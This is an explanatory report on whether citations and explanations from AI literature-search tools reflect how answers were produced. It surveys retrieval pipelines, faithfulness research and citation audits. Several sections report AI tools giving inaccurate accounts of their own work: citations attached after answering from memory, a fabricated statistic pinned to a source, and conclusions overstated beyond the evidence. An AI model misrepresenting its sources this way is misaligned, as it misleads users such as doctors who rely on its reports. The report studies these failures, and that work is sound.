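# Can the explanations given by AI research tools be trusted? The black-box problem in summarising and recommending papers

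## How AI research tools work and what they show their users

AI research tools search the scholarly literature and return recommended papers, summaries or whole reports with citations. Some are additions to library databases such as Scopus and Web of Science. Others, such as Elicit and Consensus, come from newer companies, and general chatbots such as ChatGPT now have a research mode too. Nearly all of them rely on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment of a word at a time. Training adjusts the model's parameters (or weights), the numbers that store what it has learned. With these, the model can write fluently about medicine or physics without retrieving any papers.

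Users of an AI research tool see their question and the tool's answer, but they can see or understand little of how the tool got from one to the other. Such a system is called a black box. The tools give reasons for their answers, such as a citation after a sentence, a quotation from a paper, or a line on why a paper is relevant. Someone who has no time to repeat the search must judge the answer by these reasons, so it matters a great deal whether those reasons reflect how the tool actually produced it.

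### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a doctor asks whether amlodipine, a common blood pressure drug, works in patients over 80. Few makers disclose enough for an outsider to trace how their tool would process that question from start to finish. Ai2 Scholar QA, a free tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American research institute, is an exception. Singh, Chang and colleagues (2025) released its code, prompts and search indexes, and described every step in *Ai2 Scholar QA*. Ai2 has since begun merging the tool into a larger product, Asta, and details may have changed, but the order of the steps is typical.

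A language model rewrites the user's question before it reaches the search engine, producing one version for keyword search and another for search by meaning, and picks out any limits on year, journal or field. Some products show the rewritten query. The librarian Aaron Tay, in *The reproducibility and interpretability of academic Ai search engines*, tried three library tools and found that the Web of Science Research Assistant displays the query it has generated, with a link that runs it in the ordinary database. In that format, the doctor's question would become something like: (amlodipine OR calcium channel blocker) AND (blood pressure OR hypertension) AND (elderly OR octogenarian). A reader with some training can check that line and notice a missing synonym, but can't see the vendor's instructions to the model or why it chose these synonyms over others. When Tay repeated the same question,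 the Web of Science query changed about one time in five and the Scopus AI query about one time in two. His tests were informal, but a changed query can bring in different papers, and a user who asks only once would not know.

Next the tool fetches candidate texts. Keyword search looks for the words in the question. Search by meaning uses embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a model produces from pieces of text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the tool looks for the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. This can find a paper on "hypertension in octogenarians" that shares almost no words with the doctor's question. Singh and colleagues combined the two methods over 285.6 million passages from 11.7 million papers and kept up to 256 passages for each question. A separate keyword search over abstracts added up to 20 more texts. The user sees a running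 count of papers and passages, but nobody sees why one passage scored as closer to the question than another. Tay observes that there is little to cite as a reason beyond the similarity score.

A second model, the reranker, processes the question and each passage together to score the passage's relevance, and Scholar QA keeps the 50 highest-scoring passages. Every list of results is ranked, but how much of the ranking a user can reconstruct depends on the product. When Tay ran the query displayed by the Web of Science tool, he got the same top eight papers in the same order. Primo Research Assistant, a similar tool for library catalogues, also displays its query but then reorders the top 30 results by embedding, so a user can work out why a paper is on the list much more easily than why it ranks third. Consensus narrows about 1,500 results to 20, and its ranking uses citation counts, recency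 and journal reputation as well as relevance, according to Tay's *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus*.

A language model then goes through the remaining passages, paper by paper, and copies the sentences relevant to the question. If it finds none, it drops the paper. In Scholar QA, users can click a citation to open a card with the excerpts used in the writing. This is more than most citations offer, but the card does not show what the model skipped. For example, the same trial report may include a warning that only a handful of its participants were over 80. If the model skips that sentence, the doctor will not see it on the card.

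After fetching passages, the tool gives them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes another example, OpenScholar, which searches open-access papers and adds a self-evaluation step. RAG does not confine the model to the passages. In Scholar QA, the model drafts the list of sections without using the extracted quotes and then sorts the quotes into them. If a section receives no quotes, the model writes it entirely from its parameters.

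Singh and colleagues had first tried to restrict the model to the quotes. But when the search found poor passages, the system discussed them and failed to answer the question, so the team let it write from memory and instructed it to mark such text "LLM Memory". This label is useful because, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a trustworthy synthesis should keep the reviewing system's own conclusions, among other things, distinct from findings in the papers. But the model labels its own text, so the absence of a label doesn't prove that a sentence's content came from the passages.

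Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe several ways that systems attach citations. A system can write an answer from memory and then search for a document that fits. It can also retrieve documents, use them to write the answer, and then run a new search for something to cite. Or the model can write the citations along with the text, as it does in Scholar QA. Of these, only a citation written along with the text can record how the sentence arose, though it is not guaranteed to, and the link looks the same on screen whichever method was used.

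### Tools that search many times

A single search can miss papers that a patient researcher would find by following leads, so "deep research" tools search repeatedly. They run as agents, meaning a language model chooses each next action, such as running another search, opening a page or reading a passage, based on what earlier actions returned.

Paper Finder, another Ai2 tool, works similarly but follows a more rigid plan, which Ai2 has described in some detail. A language model writes several versions of the query and sends each to three embedding indexes, while a keyword search runs alongside. The model also breaks the question into sub-criteria, which for the doctor might be "tests amlodipine", "measures blood pressure" and "participants over 80". It scores every candidate paper on each sub-criterion, then combines these into an overall score. The tool uses the best papers to write new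 queries, and also looks up the works they cite and the works that cite them. After several rounds, it stops once it has found enough relevant papers or looked at too many. This process takes minutes and many calls to the model, so by default Paper Finder runs a lighter version without the repeated rounds.

Commercial agents search more widely. OpenAI says deep research in ChatGPT breaks a problem into sub-questions, gathers sources on each and combines the results. Elsevier's LeapSpace starts from a research plan and changes its approach as results come in, according to *Six tips for getting started using Deep Research*. Elicit's Research Agent can assign parts of a question to up to ten sub-agents at once, and users can adjust a slider to set how many sources it reads and how far it follows a lead. Two doctors who ask the same question with different settings may well receive reports based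 on different evidence.

Repeating the search finds more papers but makes the result harder to trace, because each round depends on the one before. If the model gives an important trial a low score early on, the tool loses that paper and the queries and citations it would have led to. A user would have to read back through many intermediate steps to notice.

### The kinds of explanation on offer

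Makers of these tools present several sorts of material as grounds for trusting the output.

| Kind | What it is | What the doctor might see |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A reference or link attached to a claim | A link to a trial after a sentence on the size of the effect |
| Quotation | Words copied from the source | The trial's own sentence on the average fall in blood pressure |
| Relevance label or score | A mark for how well a paper fits the question | "Highly relevant", or a number |
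| Search log | A record of the queries and of the papers kept or dropped | The keyword query and the number of papers it returned |
| Reasoning trace, or a summary of it | The step-by-step text a model writes before its answer, also called chain of thought | A note that trials in older patients should come first |
| Self-explanation | An account of its own answer that a model writes for the user | "This trial is relevant because it tested amlodipine in patients over 80" |

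Elicit offers most of these. Since 30 September 2026, when Elicit merged several older functions into the Research Agent, users have been able to start with the Agent, a Research Report or a Systematic Review, which gives the most control. In a Systematic Review, Elicit screens every paper against written criteria that the user can edit, and excludes any paper that fails even one. It shows a quotation from the paper with each decision, and for each exclusion it also gives the failed criterion and a reason. A trial in patients with an average age of 62 would appear at the bottom of the doctor's results with "participants over 80" as the failed criterion, and the doctor could overrule the decision. Users can export a Research Report's list of papers, screening results and stated reasoning as a spreadsheet.

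In ChatGPT, the user can edit the research plan before the search begins. The finished report includes citations or source links, a section of sources used and a history of the activity, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*. Popular Science's *How to use ChatGPT as a personal AI research assistant* describes a panel that lists the web searches and gives reasons for the actions while the search runs. In November 2025, Google introduced Scholar Labs, which splits a question into topics, searches Google Scholar for all of them and explains how each paper it returns addresses the question (Google, 2025). Google Scholar has also added Quick Read, a short presentation of a single paper, tailored to the user's query.

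Elicit advertises that every step from search to synthesis is "documented and auditable", and OpenAI says that deep research makes reasoning and citations easier to audit. These claims conflate two kinds of record. The software logs each query as it sends it, and anyone with access to the same database can run the query again. The stated reason for excluding a paper, however, is more text from a language model. It may describe what drove the decision, or it may be the sort of sentence that usually accompanies such decisions. Elicit's export contains both kinds of record. Paper Finder's marks on sub-criteria fall somewhere between the two. They help determine the ranking because they feed into the overall score, but they don't show how the model arrived at each mark.

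### Why the route stays hidden

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity in machine learning systems: secrecy, users' lack of technical training, and the scale and workings of the systems themselves. All three occur in research tools, often in the same product.

Secrecy is the easiest to recognise. Google gave so few details about Scholar Labs that Tay had to work out how it operates from clues in its interface and some testing. In *Ai2 Paper Finder and Futurehouse PaperQA2*, Tay pointed out that Paper Finder displayed every step of its search, while Undermind, a commercial rival, hid its search behind a placeholder screen. Open tools also have closed parts. Scholar QA's code is public, but in 2025 it used Claude 3.7 to write its reports, a commercial model from Anthropic that Singh and colleagues themselves class as closed.

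Even when a maker discloses its methods, many users lack the training to use that information. Elicit has published a paragraph on how its search works. The search retrieves papers using embeddings, scores them with a "transformer-based relevance classification model", selects the top 500, and then screens those against criteria. A search specialist can learn something from this description, but most doctors cannot.

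Scale is a problem even for experts with full access. The reranker in Scholar QA has 435 million parameters. An engineer at Ai2 could print them all, along with every intermediate value in the calculation that ranked one amlodipine trial above another, and still not find a stated reason for the ranking. Disclosure and training can overcome secrecy and a lack of expertise, but they don't make a calculation of that size readable. This makes short, plain-language explanations attractive, but they are short because they leave out the calculation, so somebody has to check that they match it.

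### Support, plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation can be factually correct and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Wallat and colleagues imagine a tool that is asked for the capital of Germany and given two documents, one stating that the capital is Berlin and one praising Berlin's night-life. The model answers "Berlin" and correctly cites the first document. But a language model hardly needs a document to answer this question. It may have produced the answer from its parameters and then matched it to a document that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. This can also lead to a bad citation, if the model picks the night-life document merely because it contains the word "Berlin".

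The Berlin citation has support, meaning that the cited source contains what the sentence claims. It also has plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is true of the model. Its faithfulness, meaning whether it reflects what produced the output, is still in doubt. The citation is faithful only if the model drew on the document rather than answering from memory.

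The formal definition from Wallat and colleagues is stricter. A citation counts as faithful only if the model had retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. From here on, this report uses "faithfulness" only for the causal condition and treats support separately, because a document can also shape a sentence that it does not support. For example, a trial in middle-aged patients might lead a model to write that amlodipine works in patients over 80. Citing that trial would correctly show where the claim came from, but the trial would not support it.

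Researchers use the word "faithfulness" inconsistently. Wallat and colleagues point to earlier papers, including one by Gao and colleagues, in which "answer faithfulness" means the extent to which cited documents support a statement. Elicit uses the word in much the same way when it promises content "as faithful to the source text as possible". A high faithfulness score in such a paper therefore measures support, and may not test where the answer came from. Elicit also says it has customised its models so that summaries reflect what a paper says rather than what the model expects to be true in general. That aim is closer to the Berlin problem, but when the paper and the model's expectations agree, a correct summary looks the same whichever of them it came from.

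A doctor can read the cited trial to check whether it supports the claim, but not whether the model used it to produce the claim, because the sentence and link would look the same either way. Wallat and colleagues suspect that testing faithfulness requires evidence about how the model generated a citation, as well as the citation itself.

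## Arguments about what an explanation must do

Suppose two tools answer the doctor's question with the same sentence, "Amlodipine lowers blood pressure in patients over 80", and link to the same trial, which reports this result. One tool took the sentence from the trial, while the other wrote it from memory and attached the trial afterwards because it agreed. A doctor, a panel of heart specialists or another language model that saw only the sentence and the link would have to score both tools the same. To tell the tools apart, someone has to examine other evidence, such as the model's internal calculations or what it writes when it is given different documents.

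Tools do sometimes behave like the one that answered from memory. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested four models and found that roughly one in seven citations was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the belief that cited documents shaped the text as a critical but unverified assumption.

### When support is not enough

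The difference matters little for some purposes. A doctor who opens the cited trial and finds the result there has good evidence for the claim, however the tool produced the link. The difference becomes a problem when the user relies on the citation for more than evidence that the claim is true.

Suppose the journal retracts the trial and the tool's maker removes it from the index. If the tool had drawn on the trial, its sentence should change or disappear the next time the tool runs, unless other evidence supports it. If the tool had instead generated the sentence from its model's training, it may well produce the same sentence again and attach the closest remaining paper. The doctor would then see a claim that seems to have independent support despite the retraction. A correction causes the same problem on a smaller scale if the authors revise a figure and the model still writes the old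 one.

Checking support also covers only the papers that the tool cites. Suppose a search returns five trials, three of which found no benefit. A model that already has a favourable answer and selects papers to match it will cite the other two, and both citations will pass the check. Faithful citation would not rule out this omission, since a model can base its answer on two trials and disregard three. But post-rationalisation biases the selection towards papers that agree with what the model would have written anyway.

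The doctor may also want to know how the tool will handle the next question, perhaps about a drug approved last month. If the amlodipine answer came from the retrieved trials, it is some evidence that the tool can read trials of a new drug too. If it came from memory, it is little evidence of that, because the training text contains a great deal about amlodipine and perhaps nothing about the new drug. Researchers can measure how much explanations help people make such predictions, a property called simulatability.

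### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

The general problem predates AI research tools. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that language-processing researchers kept confusing an explanation's faithfulness to the model with its plausibility to people. They give the example of a system with an extra component that developers have trained on human-written explanations. The component learns to write what a person would find convincing, but nothing in that training ties its text to the model's actual decision. The danger is greatest when someone acts on the text as a true account of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the plausible but unfaithful explanation that comes with it for the model's reasoning.

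Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human opinion out of tests of faithfulness. People can judge how convincing an explanation sounds, but not whether it matches the model, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject comparing a model's explanations with "correct" ones written by people, which reflect what the model ought to do. An explanation of a wrong answer should show the faulty process that led to it.

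They also reject the test of whether explanations help users do their work. Their counterexample is an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their results would improve. Yet every highlight would misrepresent what influenced the model. Similarly, a research tool that happened to write fuller reasons for better papers would help the doctor choose among them, even if it had made up all the reasons.

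Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information, and a determined critic can always find a case where it fails. They propose asking how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which kinds of input. This suits research tools, which might cite faithfully on recent trials that weren't in their models' training data, but answer from memory on textbook facts and add citations afterwards. But the degree of faithfulness is hard to measure. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, existing tests rely on different indirect signs of faithfulness, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

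### Conditions for a faithful citation

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model had retrieved the cited document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. This excludes tools that write first and look for sources later, because a document found only in that later search cannot have influenced the statement. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, however well they support the text.

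For other tools, the causal requirement is hard to check directly, and Wallat and colleagues admit that their definition is somewhat abstract. They offer two conditions, both more concrete, that any faithful citation should meet. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either write a different statement or reach the same one from another source, such as a different document or its memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should not change.

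If a tester changes the trial's average fall in blood pressure from 12 points to 2 and the tool then reports 2, the document evidently affects what the tool writes. If the tool still reports 12, it may have ignored the trial all along, or it may have used the trial the first time and relied on memory when the new figure looked wrong. Because either is possible, an unchanged figure does not by itself show that the tool originally cited a trial it had not used.

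Adding irrelevant documents gives a clearer sign of an unfaithful citation. If the citation moves to a paper on the packaging of amlodipine tablets because that paper contains the right phrase, the model is probably matching words. Wallat and colleagues based an experiment on this condition, planting statements in documents that did not otherwise support them. The conditions can expose unfaithful citations, but meeting them does not prove that a citation is faithful. A model that answers from memory and then carefully matches sources to its answer would still ignore the packaging paper and cite the proper trial.

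### Models that need no explanation

Some critics think it is a mistake to explain black boxes at all. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that developers should instead build models that people can understand from the start. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that three rules anyone can read, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predict equally well.

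She also objects in principle to explaining a black box with a simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation matched completely, nobody would need the black box. Any other imitation is wrong somewhere, and the user may not know where. Even a close imitation can mislead. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce many of the predictions of one that does not. This also undermines an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind many tests of faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.

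Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for data arranged in meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests, whereas a research tool works with millions of passages of prose. Rudin thinks developers can build some interpretability into image recognition without losing accuracy, but that doesn't show that a short list of rules could match embeddings at finding a paper on "hypertension in octogenarians" for a doctor who typed "patients over 80".

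Parts of the process can still be simple, such as a keyword query. Héloïse Stevance, an astrophysicist at Oxford who builds recommendation systems for sky surveys, advises researchers to start with the simplest tool and stop if it works. If it fails, Stevance recommends in *Computers can help us to do science* that they study the failures before choosing something more complex. For the doctor, this might mean trying an ordinary database search before a research agent. However, a readable component does not make the whole tool readable. Elicit's screening criteria are easy to understand, but a language model decides whether each paper meets them. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it.

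Rudin's objection in principle has less force against citations, because a citation isn't meant to imitate the whole model. It indicates only that a particular document influenced a particular sentence, which can be true even though the citation leaves out nearly everything else the model did. The doctor can't reconstruct the tool from a citation, but may not need to.

### Reliability without explanation

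Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they had good reason to, because it relieved pain. Some philosophers take the same view of black boxes. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends a version called computational reliabilism, which holds that a doctor may believe a system's result because the system usually produces trustworthy results, even if nobody can follow its calculations. Evidence that a system is reliable comes from four sources: checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether results hold up when the model's assumptions change, the record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement.

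Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations could do this job. A program that produces a chart of how a black box works may be just as opaque as the black box, so the user needs a reason to trust the chart, and then a reason to trust that reason. This is a serious problem for explanations written by a second model. It does not affect Rudin's three rules, which need no second program, or tests in which someone alters a document and observes what the tool does, since the tester doesn't rely on the tool's own explanation.

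They do not claim that a reliable result settles what to do. If a reliable system predicts that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection, two doctors can accept the prediction and still choose different treatment. One may give antibiotics at once, while the other may wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

In their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues point out that a reliable system can become unreliable. They imagine a system that correctly treats living near a toxic factory as a sign of serious cancer. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the system may send local patients for unnecessary surgery, and this would be hard to notice without a randomised trial. Unlike aspirin, which works the same way from year to year, many algorithms change as they take in new data. Research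 tools can change overnight, because their makers often rent the language model from another company. Stevance warns that a provider can replace one version with another that gives different results. A tool's good record may then come from a version that is no longer available. Véliz and colleagues also worry that people trust automated systems too readily, even when those systems deserve a good deal of trust.

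The reliability of a literature search tool is also hard to measure. Researchers can test a program that detects skin cancer on images that experts have already labelled, but nobody has a complete list of the papers that bear on amlodipine in patients over 80. A published systematic review offers only a partial list, so a tool that found a relevant paper missing from it would seem to have made a mistake. The tool's summary is even harder to assess, since specialists can disagree about how much weight each trial deserves.

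Some of a tool's output can be checked against the paper. Software can check that a quotation appears word for word, and a reader can check whether the paper supports a sentence. A tool could do very well on both checks and still regularly miss the most important trial. Expert judgement, which Durán and Jongsma consider especially important in medicine, is of limited help with such omissions, because a specialist who knows the field well enough to notice a missing trial needs the tool least.

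Tests of faithfulness don't need an answer key. A tester can change a trial's result and compare the tool's answers before and after without knowing how well amlodipine works. Testers can therefore check faithfulness even on questions whose correct answers nobody knows yet. A tool that passes can still give a wrong answer, because it may be faithfully following a bad trial.

### The feeling of understanding

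Neither reliability nor faithfulness guarantees that someone reading the answer understands the subject. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, discuss the hope that AI will serve as an "Oracle", searching, evaluating and summarising the literature for scientists who can't keep up with it. They fear that scientists who trust such tools will believe they understand more than they do.

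The illusion of explanatory depth is the tendency to overestimate how thoroughly one understands something. Messeri and Crockett cite studies in which people who searched the internet for explanations mistook access to information for knowledge of their own. A doctor who reads a summary with links to ten trials could easily feel familiar with the trials themselves.

They also describe an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists mistake the hypotheses that AI tools can test for all the hypotheses worth testing. Similarly, someone searching the literature may mistake the papers in a tool's index for the whole literature. The illusion of objectivity is the belief that the tool has no point of view. A ranking that rewards citation counts and journal reputation, as Consensus's does, reflects a judgement about which science deserves attention, even though enthusiasts expect Oracles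 to cherry-pick less than people do.

Messeri and Crockett argue that better models will not remove these illusions and may strengthen them, because people will trust the models more. Better explanations could have the same effect. People tend to prefer simple, broad explanations, but the sense of understanding these give does not always match actual understanding. Much of this evidence comes from related settings, such as internet searches and test questions, so it does not show how strongly the illusions affect people who use research tools. Even so, a perfectly faithful citation could leave the doctor knowing that the sentence on amlodipine came from the trial, but not that only a handful of its participants were over 80.

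## Audits of whether sources support what the tools say

A researcher needs only a tool's answer and the sources it cites to check whether those sources support the answer, so outsiders can audit commercial products as well as open ones.

The most basic error such an audit can find is a reference to a paper that does not exist. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found hallucinated citation rates of between 11% and 57% in commercial models. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) found no hallucinated citations when they tested newer tools for *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* They tested products built on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and two Gemini models on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. They already knew the literature on this subject, and an earlier review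 had identified 102 articles that mention it.

The better tools have also become dependable at quoting their sources. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked three tools for a supporting quotation from each article. Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI, gave 100 quotations and Anthropic's Claude Code gave 101, all word for word. NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from documents the user uploads, also gave 101 but changed the wording of seven. On medical questions, *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 attached a word-for-word quotation to 98% of its claims and Gemini 3.8 Flash to all of them, while the older GPT-4.1 mini did so for at most 63%. Even a word-for-word quotation may not support the claim it is attached to.

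### Working links, unsupported facts

Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers ran a larger audit. They drew 130 research questions on varied topics from two existing test sets and gave them to agents running on 14 language models. Each agent searched the web and wrote a report with citations. Software then matched the reports' sentences with their citations, downloaded the cited pages and recorded whether each link worked. A language model judged whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence citing it, and whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates.

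| Model | Links that work | Pages on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex | 97% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 88% | 52% |
| Pixtral Large | 100% | 65% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
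| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 61% | 34% |
| OSS-120B | 84% | 69% | 24% |

Most attempts by the open-source models Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B produced no properly cited report. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but factual support ranged from 39% to 77%. If the doctor clicks a link and finds a page about amlodipine, the page may still not contain the figure in the sentence that cites it.

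Onweller and colleagues then capped the number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make. Factual support fell as the cap rose:

| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 46% | 43% | 38% | 36% | 37% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 74% | 69% | 61% | 62% | 59% | 58% |

The links kept working and the pages stayed on topic at every depth, with scores above 92%. Support fell by an average of about 42 percentage points (written as 42% in the paper), with drops of 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up or misattribute facts when they have too many passages to combine. The drop matters for deep research tools because their selling point is that they search more.

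### How much weight the figures can bear

Some of the scoring rules lower the support scores. The judge failed a sentence if the page contradicted it, if the page did not mention the fact, or if the judge was uncertain. These rules make sense for testing whether a reader can confirm a sentence from its link, but a score of 39% does not mean that 61% of the sentences were false.

The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. If a tool wrote three sentences of background on blood pressure and a fourth on a trial, then linked to the trial, the first three might fail even though the link was probably only for the fourth. The judge also compared each sentence with one page at a time, so a sentence that combined two trials and correctly cited both could fail twice. Another rule made passing easier, because a sentence passed if the page was merely consistent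 with it.

The judge received only the first 5,000 characters of a page, roughly 800 words, when it checked the topic. The paper gives no limit for the factual check. If a similar limit applied, any result further down a long page would have counted as absent. Paywalls could have the same effect where a link opens only a paper's abstract but the cited figure is in the full text.

Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand to calibrate it, but they do not report how often they agreed with it. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight such judges on deliberately hard citations, fewer than one in five of which had real factual support. Even the best judge scored only 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The test could not reliably distinguish the eight judges' performance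 on this task.

The size of Onweller's test is unclear too. The paper reports that Pixtral Large produced properly cited reports for 16.7% of questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 83.3%, but no whole number of questions out of 130 gives either figure. All the success rates fit 30 questions, so each model may have answered far fewer than 130. The paper also doesn't give the number of citations behind each search-depth figure. In the main test, the commercial models made 73 to 211 tool calls, and GPT-5.4 reached 48% support. If those counts are per question, its support rates of 37% and 17% at caps of 100 and 150 calls look oddly low. The downward trend is easier to believe than the size of the fall because the trend appears in both models.

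PricewaterhouseCoopers makes none of the models, but the paper recommends that developers adopt the kind of monitoring it presents. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so readers can't rely on the table to choose a product now.

### Where the errors enter

A developer cannot tell from a low score what went wrong. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source research systems in which agents pass text along a chain. Typically, a searcher collects passages, a researcher turns them into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues had a language model compare each inadequately cited sentence in a final report with the text the orchestrator had received. The model stopped if the orchestrator had introduced the error; otherwise, it followed the matching passage back to the agent that wrote it and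 repeated the comparison.

Nvidia's AI-Q adequately cited 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation, compared with 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. The researcher made mistakes more often, in 71% of its sampled sentences compared with 31% of the orchestrator's, but not everything in the researcher's notes reaches the report.

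Only about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were statements that went beyond what the agent had received. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a link. If an orchestrator merged notes on two amlodipine trials into one sentence and kept only one link, a doctor who opened that trial would find support for only half of the sentence and might conclude that the tool had made up the other half. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were inventions, and the orchestrator repeatedly attached a precise but fabricated statistic to a source that did not contain it.

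Agents made the fewest errors when they handled one document at a time. AI-Q's extracts from single pages were faulty in 3.8% of cases, whereas its summaries of all the pages from a search were faulty in 62%. This fits the decline that Onweller and colleagues found with more searching. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), Chaganti, an independent researcher, tested a small model that runs on a laptop. The share of supported claims rose from 45% to 58% when the model saw 1,500 characters of each retrieved paper instead of 400. A model can evidently benefit from seeing more of each paper and still do worse when it has more papers to combine. Hirsch and Chaganti both use the term "faithfulness", but they measure whether sources support the claims.

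Hirsch and colleagues also tried to improve AI-Q's citations by telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information. The share of adequately cited sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.6% over 50 questions, but each figure has a standard error of three to four percentage points, so the real gain could be much smaller. The study's automatic verdicts matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

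### Claims broader than the evidence

A sentence can pass a check for support and still overstate the findings. Suppose amlodipine lowered blood pressure in a trial of 300 patients over 12 weeks, and a summary states that amlodipine lowers blood pressure. A lenient judge would accept this, though the summary omits who took the drug and for how long.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Most of the models generalised more broadly than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of overgeneralising were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for summaries written by people (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Peters and Chin-Yee describe this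 as "nearly five times more likely", but a ratio of odds is not a ratio of probabilities. If 20% of the human summaries overgeneralised, this odds ratio would mean that about 55% of the models' summaries did, which is less than three times the human rate.

Those models are now old, but Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) found the same tendency in recent ones in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They call a conclusion "smoothed" if the evidence supports part of it but the whole is too strong or too broad. To detect this, one language model searches the report's cited documents for passages that support the conclusion, while another looks for passages that limit or contradict it. A judge weighs both sets of passages and scores the conclusion from 1 to 5, where 3 or more means it is materially overstated.

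Across four sets of questions, the judge gave such scores to 25–27% of the conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol, 45–54% of those from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% of those from Gemini Deep Research. These rates are rough, because when two people scored 73 of the claims, one confirmed only 62% of those the judge marked as materially overstated. The two people gave identical scores to only 58% of the claims, so the task is hard for humans as well.

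The agents may overstate conclusions partly because they read so little. On one set of questions, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and worked mostly from short search excerpts, while Claude Sonnet 5 fetched 2% of its cited pages in full. An excerpt often gives the main result and leaves out the limits that appear later in the paper. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instruction alone reduced the share as much.

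### What a sentence-by-sentence audit misses

An audit that checks a report sentence by sentence cannot detect what the tool left out, such as the warning that only a handful of the trial's participants were over 80. The method of Singha Roy and colleagues can catch this omission because it searches the cited documents for limits on the claim, but it would miss an unfavourable trial that the report never cites.

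To count omissions, an auditor needs a list of the articles that should be included. Al Kalbani and colleagues used the 102 articles from the earlier review. ChatGPT's deep research found 40 of them, Claude's web interface found seven, and all five search tools together found 57. An audit that checks only whether sources support the claims could give a report based on those seven articles a perfect score. Much of the problem was limited access to articles. Searching through a university library login raised the number Codex found from 42 to 82 and the number Claude Code found from 15 to 79.

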